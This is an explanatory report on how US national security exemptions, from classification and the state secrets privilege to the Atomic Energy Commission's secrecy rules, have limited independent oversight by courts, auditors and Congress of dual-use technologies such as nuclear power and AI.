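# How national security exemptions have affected independent oversight of dual-use technologies

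## What is a national security exemption, and whose scrutiny does it limit?

A national security exemption is a rule that removes or weakens an ordinary legal duty on stated security grounds. The duty may be to disclose records, undergo an audit, answer a lawsuit, compete for a contract or obey a safety regulator. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework that lets federal agencies examine the most capable AI models before release, but it did not publish the text and kept the benchmarks and thresholds secret (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The administration had still not released the text in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

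AI is a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and bombs, and encryption can protect both bank transfers and military orders. Exemptions cause particular problems for such technologies because rules that officials write for military uses tend to carry over to civilian ones. The people who then bear the risk, such as the neighbors of a nuclear plant, usually have no right to see the evidence about it.

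Independent oversight is scrutiny of an agency or company by a body it does not control. Courts, auditors, legislatures, separate regulators and outside experts can all provide it, but an agency's own safety office cannot, no matter how competent its staff are.

Political scientists call the step that usually comes before an exemption securitization. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes it as a process of persuasion. A leader or official presents something as a threat to survival, and if an audience accepts the claim, measures that normal politics would not tolerate become acceptable. If the audience rejects the claim, the issue stays in ordinary politics, with its hearings and budget fights. The theory does not settle whether a threat is real, which seriously limits its use in deciding whether an exemption is justified. It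 does explain why exemptions last. Once the public has accepted that a field such as codebreaking needs special treatment, officials no longer have to argue for each use of that treatment, and the book describes the result as "black security boxes" within the political process.

### How the US government makes information secret

When the executive branch classifies information, it marks it as secret and limits access to people with a clearance and a need to know. Presidents have regulated classification by executive order since the early Cold War. As of August 2026, the rules are in *Executive Order 13526* (2010).

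The process starts when an official decides that disclosing information would be likely to damage national security. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority may make this original decision. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations in fiscal 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system. The official classifies the information as Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The agency records the decision in a classification guide for its staff.

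Most secret documents are created when people reuse information that someone else has already classified. An analyst who summarizes a Secret cable in a new memo must carry the marking over. Clearance holders can generally classify documents this way, so the original decisions of a small group affect how a very large one must mark its work.

To read the result, a person needs a clearance (an official finding that he or she is trustworthy), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. The last condition matters for oversight because an auditor with a Top Secret clearance may still be told that she does not need a given file. If she does read it, the agreement forbids her to tell the public what she found.

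Secrecy can then end after a set time or on request. The classifying official sets an expiry date up to 25 years ahead, and records of permanent historical value become public automatically at 25 years unless an exception applies. When someone requests release, the agency that classified the information decides, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. If the agency refuses, or takes more than a year to give a first answer, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House, so the appeal stays within the executive branch.

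In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, while about 1,200 waited. If appeals kept arriving and closing at that rate, the queue would take around fifty years to clear. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) allows the panel to send a case back to an agency that missed its one-year deadline, which gives the agency another year.

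A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons information, which it calls Restricted Data. This information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, without an official having to classify it, and stays secret until the government removes it from the category.

### Who does the overseeing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its head serves a single fifteen-year term, which gives the office some independence from any one president. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

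Inspectors general run audit and investigation offices inside agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. In the large departments, the president, not the department's secretary, can remove them. This arrangement gives them better access than an outsider would have but less independence than GAO.

The Senate and House created their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations exposed illegal spying on Americans. The president must by law keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Their members can read a great deal that other legislators never see, but they read it behind closed doors and usually cannot show it to outside specialists who could judge whether an agency's account is technically sound.

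### The main kinds of exemption

Secrecy is the best-known exemption, but several others work without a single secret document. The table gives one US legal instrument for each kind.

| Kind of exemption | Legal instrument | What it permits | Overseer it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of information | Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | Agencies may withhold properly classified records | Journalists, researchers and other requesters |
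| Privilege in court | State secrets privilege (*United States v. Reynolds*, 1953) | The government may keep evidence out of a lawsuit, which can end the suit | Judges, and the people who sue |
| Exclusion from judicial review | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Officials may control exports of dual-use goods outside the ordinary law for challenging agencies in court | Federal courts |
| Limits on audit | Inspector General Act, provisions on the Department of Defense | The secretary of defense may stop an audit on security grounds, but must give Congress the reasons | The department's inspector general |
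| Exemption from a safety or environmental regulator | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main hazardous waste law | The president may exempt a federal site for a year at a time, with renewals | The Environmental Protection Agency and state regulators |
| Exception to competitive procurement | Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 | An agency may restrict bidding if open competition would reveal its needs and compromise security | Rival firms, and GAO, which hears their protests |

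In practice the instruments reinforce one another. A firm cannot protest a contract it never hears about. A worker who falls ill at an exempt waste site may find that the records she needs are classified, and that the government claims privilege over them if she sues. This can happen even when the contracting officer and the environmental regulator both act in good faith.

### The case for exemptions

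A public audit of a weapon's weaknesses can also show foreign militaries how to defeat it. During the Second World War, the Allies read German and Japanese messages, an advantage that lasted only while the enemy did not suspect it. Publishing an account of what that work cost and achieved would have ended the advantage. Disclosure can also endanger individuals. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold the identities of Soviet sources to Moscow, and several of them were dead within a few years.

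Confidential oversight reduces the risk of disclosure but does not remove it. Every additional reader may talk or be recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A judge or auditor may also fail to recognize that a minor technical detail would be useful to an adversary who already has related information. Defenders of exemptions add that an elected president answers to voters for these judgments, while a judge or auditor would not, even if a disclosure led to deaths.

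The evidence is also biased, because the failures of secret programs tend to reach the newspapers eventually, while many of their successes stay secret. A history based on public records will therefore probably overstate the harm that exemptions do and understate the protection they give.

### The evidence of overclassification

Even people who accept all of this have long argued that the government keeps far too much secret. The most authoritative statement of this view came in 1997 from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and usually called the Moynihan Commission. Congress had created it, and its report was unanimous. Its members, who included a former CIA director and the conservative senator Jesse Helms, were not natural opponents of secrecy, and they agreed in their *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997)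 that some secrecy is "vital to save lives".

The commission's central idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. It grows as other regulation does, but without the usual complaints to check it, because the public cannot know its content or extent. Outside the nuclear field, no statute defined what could be secret, so in the commission's words secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". Officials made an estimated 3.6 million classification decisions in 1995, nearly 400,000 of them at the Top Secret level. More than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still classified.

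The commission thought that excess secrecy weakened the protection of real secrets, because officials stopped respecting the markings and leaked whenever it suited them. It proposed a law under which classification would lapse after ten years unless the agency justified an extension, and an independent office with the power to demand compliance. About twenty years later, a witness told Congress that most of these recommendations had never been carried out, according to testimony published on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. One was partly carried out when President Obama set up a National Declassification Center by executive order.

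The newest official figures offer limited support for the same conclusion. Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The errors they describe are mostly faulty markings, such as a missing list of sources or the wrong classification period, and a badly marked document may still need protection. Their review of nine classification guides is stronger evidence, since staff copy their decisions from these guides. Eight were deficient in some respect, and three either gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the user's judgment.

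Appeal results are stronger evidence that agencies withhold material too long. Of the 33 documents the appeals panel reviewed in fiscal 2024, it released 20 in full and 6 in part. Agencies had until then withheld all of one set, on US involvement in Laos in 1961. These documents are not a random sample, because people appeal when they expect to win or care strongly about the subject. Still, the agencies had refused in every case, and officials from elsewhere in the executive at least partly overruled them in about four cases out of five.

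Nobody can say with confidence how large the problem of overclassification is. The office's latest statistics include no count of new secrets to compare with the 1995 figure, and it considers the cost data too erratic to draw reliable conclusions from. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether spending or bookkeeping had changed. Its director nonetheless wrote to the president in August 2025 of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification".

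Delays in declassification affect even prominent overseers. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, wanted its records made public. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists seventeen interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda before the attacks among the records still classified.

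### Three tests for comparing exemptions

Nuclear plants, encryption, surveillance and weapons contracts differ too much for a single measure of harm. Three questions do apply to all of them:

- **Access:** could the overseer see the evidence?
- **Power:** could it change the outcome?
- **Delay:** how long did errors stay hidden?

Access to information and the power to act on it do not always go together. A committee may see all the information about a program but be unable to stop it, while a court that could halt the program may never learn that it exists. Delay in discovering errors is harder to measure than either access or power, because its length is known only for errors that have come to light. Any average leaves out the errors that are still hidden.

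An invented case shows how the tests work. Suppose a defense ministry develops a collision-warning system used in both fighter jets and airliners. In year one its engineers discover that the system fails in heavy rain, and the ministry classifies the test results because an enemy could exploit the flaw. In year three an auditor with a clearance asks for the results and receives a two-page summary. She recommends that airlines stop relying on the system in storms. The ministry rejects this advice, and secrecy law forbids her to warn the airlines herself. In year eight an accident investigator independently finds the flaw and publishes it.

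The auditor had partial access, since she saw a summary and not the data, and she could only advise. The delay was seven years for the public and two for the auditor. Whether the secrecy was justified depends on how many military pilots would have died if an enemy had learned of the flaw in the first year, which the tests do not measure.

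## Why do judges accept security claims they cannot test?

Courts have more direct power over a government agency than any other overseer. They can order officials to hand over documents, make the government pay damages and halt a program. Yet American judges usually defer when officials say that evidence is too sensitive to produce. A rule from a lawsuit over a plane crash lets them do so without seeing the evidence, and they often do.

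### The crash behind *United States v. Reynolds*

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off from an Air Force base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed near the town of Waycross. Nine of the thirteen people aboard died, including three civilian engineers whose employers were helping to develop the equipment. The engineers' widows sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which made the government liable for negligence on the same terms as a private person. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crewmen.

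The Air Force changed its reasons for refusing to release the papers as the case went on. In July 1950 its secretary, Thomas Finletter, wrote to the trial judge that accident reports had to stay confidential to protect flying safety, but he did not mention military secrets. In August he filed a formal claim of privilege that repeated this argument and added that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. The service's chief lawyer swore that releasing the papers would seriously hamper national security. He also offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified.

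Judge William Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to show the documents to him alone, and it refused. He treated the government's negligence as proved, the same penalty any private party would have faced, and awarded damages. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld his ruling. Judge Albert Maris (1951), in *Reynolds v. United States*, reasoned that judges could be trusted to guard secrets, and that letting a department head make the final decision on privilege would hand over the courts' work. He warned that it was "but a small step" from the government's position to withholding records because they embarrassed officials.

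In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. In *United States v. Reynolds*, Chief Justice Fred Vinson (1953) set out the procedure that courts still follow. The head of the department that holds the information must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. How hard the judge should probe depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege applies no matter how great that need is.

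A judge can accept a secrecy claim without seeing the evidence. Vinson based this rule on the right against self-incrimination, which a witness would lose if he had to explain fully why an answer would incriminate him. He reasoned that if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the court should likewise not insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". He thought the circumstances were enough in this case because the plane had been testing secret equipment that the report might mention, and the widows could have questioned the survivors instead. Vinson wrote that judges must not abandon control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but he upheld the claim without reading the report. The widows settled for 75% of the original award.

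### What the report contained, and why the case stayed closed

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash. In 2000 she learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered the report on the crash. It contained no secret information about the equipment, as Louis Fisher told the Senate in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* (2008). Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, had written a book on the case.

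The investigators had instead found a series of Air Force mistakes, which the journalist Barry Siegel lists in a friend-of-the-court brief (*Brief for Professor Barry Siegel as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, 2021). The bomber lacked heat shields, which led to the engine fire. The crew shut down a working engine by accident, and nobody had briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. Siegel also found that the Air Force had downgraded the report from Secret to Restricted, then the lowest marking, a week before Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the report. No one told any of the three courts about the downgrade.

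The families went back to court and argued that the government had obtained the 1953 ruling by fraud. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005) rejected the claim, writing for the same Philadelphia appeals court that had once sided with the widows. He held that to reopen a case that had reached the Supreme Court, the families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud that was aimed at the court and deceived it.

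The decision depended on what "its" meant in Finletter's objection to disclosing the aircraft's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" referred to the bomber, his statement was true, because an accident report does describe how a bomber works. The widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way before the Supreme Court. Aldisert concluded that the statement had an obvious truthful reading, so there was no perjury and therefore no fraud.

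The judge added that he would have owed the government some deference even on a narrower reading, because nobody could now say what might have interested a Soviet spy. The report revealed, for instance, that the mission needed a plane able to fly at 20,000 feet. Fisher answers that newspapers had reported this the day after the crash. The head of the Air Force had also said publicly in 1947 that the Soviet Union had its own copies of the B-29.

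*Herring* left the judgment in place but did not settle whether the privilege claim had been justified. The Supreme Court had protected a document because it feared what the document might contain, and that fear was mistaken. A victim's daughter, rather than any overseer, discovered the error nearly 47 years after the Court's ruling.

### How the privilege removes evidence or ends a suit

The *Reynolds* ruling removed one piece of evidence from a trial that could otherwise continue. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, compares it with an older and more drastic rule from *Totten v. United States* (1876). In that case, the estate of a Civil War spy sued for the $200 a month that President Lincoln had promised him. The Supreme Court held that a court could not hear the suit at all, because its subject was a secret contract.

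Lower courts have since used the evidence rule to dismiss whole suits, as the older rule does. A judge may dismiss a suit because the plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secret material, because the defendant needs that material for a valid defense, or because the judge thinks any trial would risk exposing the secret. A plaintiff may therefore lose even with enough public evidence to make a case.

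The "mosaic" theory widened the privilege further. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War wanted to know only whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The appeals court in Washington refused, because a foreign analyst could combine thousands of harmless-looking details into a damaging picture. Intelligence services do combine information this way, but the theory removes the most obvious sign of an excessive claim, because a judge can no longer object that a withheld fact is trivial. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a suit to enforce the hazardous waste law at a secret Air Force site, another appeals court let the government withhold unclassified information on the same ground.

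After the September 2001 attacks, the government more often asked courts to dismiss entire cases. Khaled El-Masri alleged that the CIA had kidnapped him and held him in Afghanistan for five months before realizing it had the wrong man. An appeals court dismissed his suit in 2007. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a private company, alleging that it had arranged the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. A narrowly divided appeals court ended that case too, although the government had publicly acknowledged that the program existed.

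In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had tortured, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland. A majority of the Supreme Court nevertheless accepted that the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation, which could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services, and ordered the case dismissed.

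Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, wanted a judge to examine the evidence privately first. A commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law quotes his remark that "the privilege is no blunderbuss". The majority replied that the government might be unable to prove its need for secrecy without revealing the secret. That argument is much stronger against a public hearing than against a private reading by a judge.

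Scholars disagree about how much *Zubaydah* changed. The majority kept the rule that the government must justify its claim, and the case concerned a request for evidence rather than a suit for damages, so *The Chamber of Secrets* (Murphy 2025) goes too far in calling it the end of real judicial review of state secrets. *The State Secrets Sidestep* (Goitein) argues more cautiously that *Zubaydah* and *FBI v. Fazaga*, a surveillance case of the same year, left the basic questions open, including when a privilege claim justifies dismissing a suit.

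### What judges do when the law tells them to look

Congress gave judges a very different instruction in the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA). When an agency refuses to release a record, the requester can sue, the agency must justify its refusal, and the judge must decide the question afresh. An early test involved Exemption 1, which covers classified records, after Representative Patsy Mink and other members of Congress asked for the advice President Nixon had received on a planned underground nuclear explosion in Alaska.

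In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act's national security exemption covered whatever the executive had classified, and that judges had no authority to inspect classified documents privately to separate the secret parts from the rest. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but blamed Congress, writing that it had provided no way to question a decision to classify a document, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" that decision was.

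Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto. It limited Exemption 1 to records that are "in fact properly classified" and allowed judges to examine any withheld record in private. But the legislators who settled the final text wrote in their report that courts should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn account of why it had classified a record, which gave judges a reason to use their new power sparingly.

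Judges have mostly been sparing in examining withheld documents themselves. An agency normally submits a sworn declaration and an index that describes each document. According to *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020), courts accept these papers if the explanation seems "logical and plausible". An exception shows what this practice can miss. In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Department of Defense for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. About 2,000 documents were in dispute, so the court took the unusual step of appointing an expert to examine a sample. Seven years into the lawsuit, the expert questioned several of the refusals, and the department agreed to look again. The papers it then released included the text of an Associated Press news report, which its earlier submissions had not identified as such.

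Perlin tested whether thin submissions affect the outcome. She graded the government's court papers in Exemption 1 cases by quality and compared the grades with the rulings. Courts upheld the government in 76.2% of the cases with substandard papers, and quality made no statistically significant difference to who won. Some of those records may have been properly withheld, because an official can describe a real secret badly. The study may also have missed a modest effect. Still, it is good evidence that poor explanations do little harm to the government's case, so agencies have little reason to write better ones.

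*[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) examines when judges order disclosure, using Exemption 1 rulings by the federal trial court in Washington and by the appeals courts. The best predictor of release was who the parties were. Politics seemed to make no difference at most courts, but at the appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, panels with a Republican majority had never ordered disclosure. Both patterns suggest that the content of the documents is not all that decides these cases. The paper also suggests that judges are subject to a "secrecy heuristic", a tendency to think information more accurate because it is secret.

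Courts review some records even less closely. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute tells an agency to withhold, so the judge asks only whether the statute applies and whether the record falls under it. Congress passed such a law for the National Security Agency in 1959. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA* describes a ruling that let the agency withhold an almost sixty-year-old report on the 1967 Israeli attack on the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Under this exemption, the agency need not show that releasing such an old document could still do harm.

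### How often the government claims the privilege

Researchers have argued mainly about how often the government invokes the state secrets privilege. Siegel counts five uses between 1953 and 1976, and 62 in the following 24 years. Critics said that President George W. Bush's administration had expanded the privilege again. The law professor Robert Chesney disputed this in *State Secrets and the Limits of National Security Litigation* (2007), a survey of the rulings since *Reynolds*. In a draft quoted in Aftergood's *Revisiting the State Secrets Privilege* (2006), he concluded that the Bush administration did not differ "qualitatively or quantitatively" from its predecessors.

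The two accounts can both be right, since most of the growth Siegel describes came before Bush took office. Suits against intelligence agencies also became more common after the scandals of the 1970s, so a rise in claims does not necessarily mean that officials became less scrupulous. The totals depend heavily on what a researcher includes. Cassman (2015), in *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe*, assembled more than 300 cases by counting both the evidence privilege and the bar on whole suits. Published rulings also leave out disputes that plaintiffs dropped or settled before a ruling, and nobody knows how many people never sued because they expected the privilege to defeat them.

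### Duties that no court can enforce

Secrecy can leave a legal duty in place but remove any way to check that officials have obeyed it. The Navy built bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and local groups sued because it had not published a study of the environmental risks. The Navy's long-standing policy was to neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons were at any site. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that if the Navy planned to store them there, it had to prepare the study for its own use but could keep it classified under Exemption 1. Because the plan itself was secret, no plaintiff could establish that the duty applied, and the Court concluded that whether the Navy had complied was "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case".

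The groups gained no access, and the court could not give them any. Justice Harry Blackmun stressed in a separate opinion that the duty still bound the Navy. But only the Navy's own officials could know whether they had met it, so residents near the bunkers had to rely on them.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned who may see secrets. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the civil service appeals board could not review the reasons for the denial. It reasoned that predicting who could be trusted with secrets was the executive's job, and that courts should hesitate to intervene unless Congress had clearly told them to. Government lawyers have since cited *Egan* far beyond employment disputes. The case matters for oversight because outside lawyers, experts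 and auditors need clearances too, so the executive can influence who examines it.

### Are judges right to defer?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend judicial deference at length in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that in an emergency, judges know less than officials and act more slowly. Judges also have no better record of weighing security against liberty, so their review adds new errors without reliably removing old ones. Disclosing a secret also cannot be undone, while a later court can in principle correct a wrong refusal to disclose.

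The argument is strongest where the question is what an adversary could do with a piece of information. A judge may have no idea whether it matters that an aircraft flies at a certain height. But the mistake in *Reynolds* was different. The Court had to know whether an accident report described secret electronics, and any careful reader could have answered that. The case was a claim for damages over an old crash, so speed was irrelevant. *Herring* also weakens the point about later correction, because the courts treated the settlement as final even after the report became public.

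Officials defending a lawsuit also have an interest in its outcome. Fisher points to the wartime cases on the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The War Department accused them of signaling to enemy ships, and the Justice Department did not clearly tell the Supreme Court that two federal agencies had disproved the charge. In 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold warned that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would gravely endanger the country. The Court allowed publication, and in a 1989 newspaper article Griswold admitted that he knew of no sign that it had put the country at risk. Judges have rarely rejected a security claim whose author later reported the outcome. But this case concerned a history, so it is weaker evidence that judges can assess claims about current operations.

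Judges do not seem to defer simply because they trust the agencies. Judge Anthony Trenga interviewed 31 federal judges about state secrets claims for *What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (2018), and some described "egregious" overclassification and agencies that could not think in terms of limits. A judge who holds that view and still accepts most claims may be responding to the consequences of a mistake. People will know which judge ordered a disclosure that leads to a death, but they will usually not find out when a judge wrongly keeps a document secret.

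Criminal trials are a practical test of whether courts can handle secrets. Before 1980, a defendant with access to classified information could threaten to reveal it in court to press prosecutors to drop the case. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the defendant gives notice of the secrets he expects to use, and the judge holds a closed hearing on whether each one is relevant and admissible. If a secret is, the government may offer a summary or an agreed statement of facts in its place. The judge accepts the substitute if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to defend himself as the secret would. If the judge rejects it and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge may dismiss the charges.

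Judges have used their power to dismiss a prosecution when the government withholds evidence. In 1989 one dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged with lying to investigators about secret aid to Nicaraguan rebels, after the attorney general refused to release information that the defense needed. The prosecution ended without that information becoming public. Siegel also says he knows of no politically sensitive leak from the judicial branch. He was writing as an advocate, and the absence of known leaks is imperfect evidence, but decades of closed hearings make it hard to argue that showing a document to a judge is equivalent to publishing it.

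In 1953, Vinson identified a limit to the comparison with civil suits. A prosecutor chooses to bring a case and can drop it, but the government does not choose who sues it. If the government always lost when it refused to produce secrets, people might invent claims about secret programs to collect money. Maris had proposed a narrower rule, under which the judge would read the documents first. The government would pay only if it refused to show them to the judge, or if it still withheld them after the judge found no valid secret. This would have exposed false claims of secrecy without making the government pay to protect real secrets. Senators proposed a bill in 2008 to make courts examine the evidence, and similar bills followed, but none became law.

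### Why weak review can still change behavior

Judges can influence agencies without ruling against them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes this in *The Observer Effect* (2013). Officials who expect a court to examine a security policy often revise it beforehand, so that the government can defend it or avoid a ruling. In April 2009, for example, a federal judge ruled that some foreign prisoners at Bagram air base in Afghanistan could challenge their detention. The government appealed, and in September it submitted its brief along with new procedures for reviewing each prisoner's case. It won the appeal in 2010 but kept the new procedures.

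The Justice Department's rules on state secrets may be another example. *The Shadow of State Secrets* records that the attorney general created a review committee for privilege claims in September 2009, while surveillance and torture suits were before the courts and reform bills were before Congress. The policy forbade using the privilege to conceal illegal acts or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the policy changed, because plaintiffs have no right to enforce it and never see the claims the committee turns down.

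Deeks's argument gives a reason to keep even deferential review, but the effect depends on officials believing that a judge might examine what they do. Each ruling that lets the government win on its own description of the evidence weakens that belief. The effect is weakest for completely secret programs, because officials have little reason to prepare for a lawsuit when nobody outside knows about the program.

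## Who could check the Atomic Energy Commission?

From 1947 to January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission made America's nuclear weapons and decided what the public could know about them. From 1954, it also promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. Its main outside check was a single committee of Congress.

### How Congress made a whole subject secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy from the Army, which had built the bomb in the wartime Manhattan Project, to five civilian commissioners. The original bill was liberal toward scientific research. But in February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the Manhattan Project's commander told a closed session that a British physicist had passed information to Soviet agents. Members toughened the bill and changed the title of one section from "Dissemination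 of Information" to "Control of Information".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a category that makes nuclear information secret from the moment it exists. It covers all data on designing, making and using atomic weapons, on producing their plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy, so civilian power fell under the same rule as bombs. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the 1946 act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes to have set up a program for restricting information.

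At first officials rarely released anything from the category, and scientists could not tell what they were free to publish. In 1950 the commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*, and the magazine changed the text and burned 3,000 printed copies. The commission thought its early hydrogen bomb work was too secret to share even with the Military Liaison Committee, the armed forces' link to the agency.

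In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under license. The commission could now declassify whole categories of data, and it released much of what utilities needed to build power plants. It also had to set safety rules for an industry that Congress wanted it to create.

### A committee with access and power

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation, and every nuclear bill went to it. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Department of Defense for its nuclear work and required all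 other agencies to answer the committee's questions on the subject.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had far better access to information than other legislators did. Senator Stuart Symington served for eighteen years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had, or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee could also stop some of the commission's plans. From 1951 the commission had to submit any plan to exchange secret data with another country to the committee thirty days before it took effect, so that Congress could block it. Later amendments extended this requirement to other decisions, including some on classification and long-term electricity contracts. The committee seldom needed this veto, because commission officials usually reached an agreement with its members first. (In 1983 the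 Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not veto executive actions in this way.) By 1963 all the commission's programs needed authorizing legislation, which the committee wrote. If the House and Senate passed different versions, committee members negotiated for both chambers.

Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy defended their right to be kept informed about the commission's work. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld some information, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The senators on the committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

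### How the overseer became a sponsor

The members used this power mainly to expand the nuclear program. They defended the commission's budget against the House Appropriations Committee, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to win a compromise. From 1957 they used authorizing bills to start projects that the executive opposed. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the commission decided. When Symington joined, he was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

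A committee that helps to make a decision has little reason to expose the decision's faults later. Other legislators lacked the data to do so easily. In a 1961 study that the Congressional Research Service quotes at length, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal observed that Congress usually received one finished proposal instead of a choice, and that few members outside the committee knew much about the subject. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

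Admirers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy see the same record as a success. Green and Rosenthal thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the nation's history and believed that nuclear technology would have been much less advanced without it. The 9/11 Commission, which called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in 2004, offered the Joint Committee as one of two models for reform, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the intelligence committees already had the same legal right to information, so the wording of the law cannot explain why the Joint Committee was more powerful. It put more weight on the members' shared commitment to nuclear power, the indifference of most other legislators, and an executive branch that rarely resisted.

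Admirers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy are right that it was powerful, but the achievements they list are programs it started or rescued, including the hydrogen bomb, the first nuclear submarine and civilian nuclear power. These are weak evidence that it would have found or corrected the commission's mistakes.

### The human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected eighteen people with plutonium. In December 1946 the project's former deputy medical director recommended declassifying a report on two of them, because the rules then allowed its release. Two months later a declassification officer refused. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* (1995), the officer objected that the experiments exposed the government to a "devastating lawsuit" and that the report's cold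 tone would have a very poor effect on the public. President Clinton had appointed the committee's fourteen members, all private citizens, in January 1994 to investigate government-funded experiments.

In an April 1947 memo, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the commission gave its declassification office a general instruction to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to classify such papers as secret. The public learned of the memo some 47 years later, when the Advisory Committee released it with other documents, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

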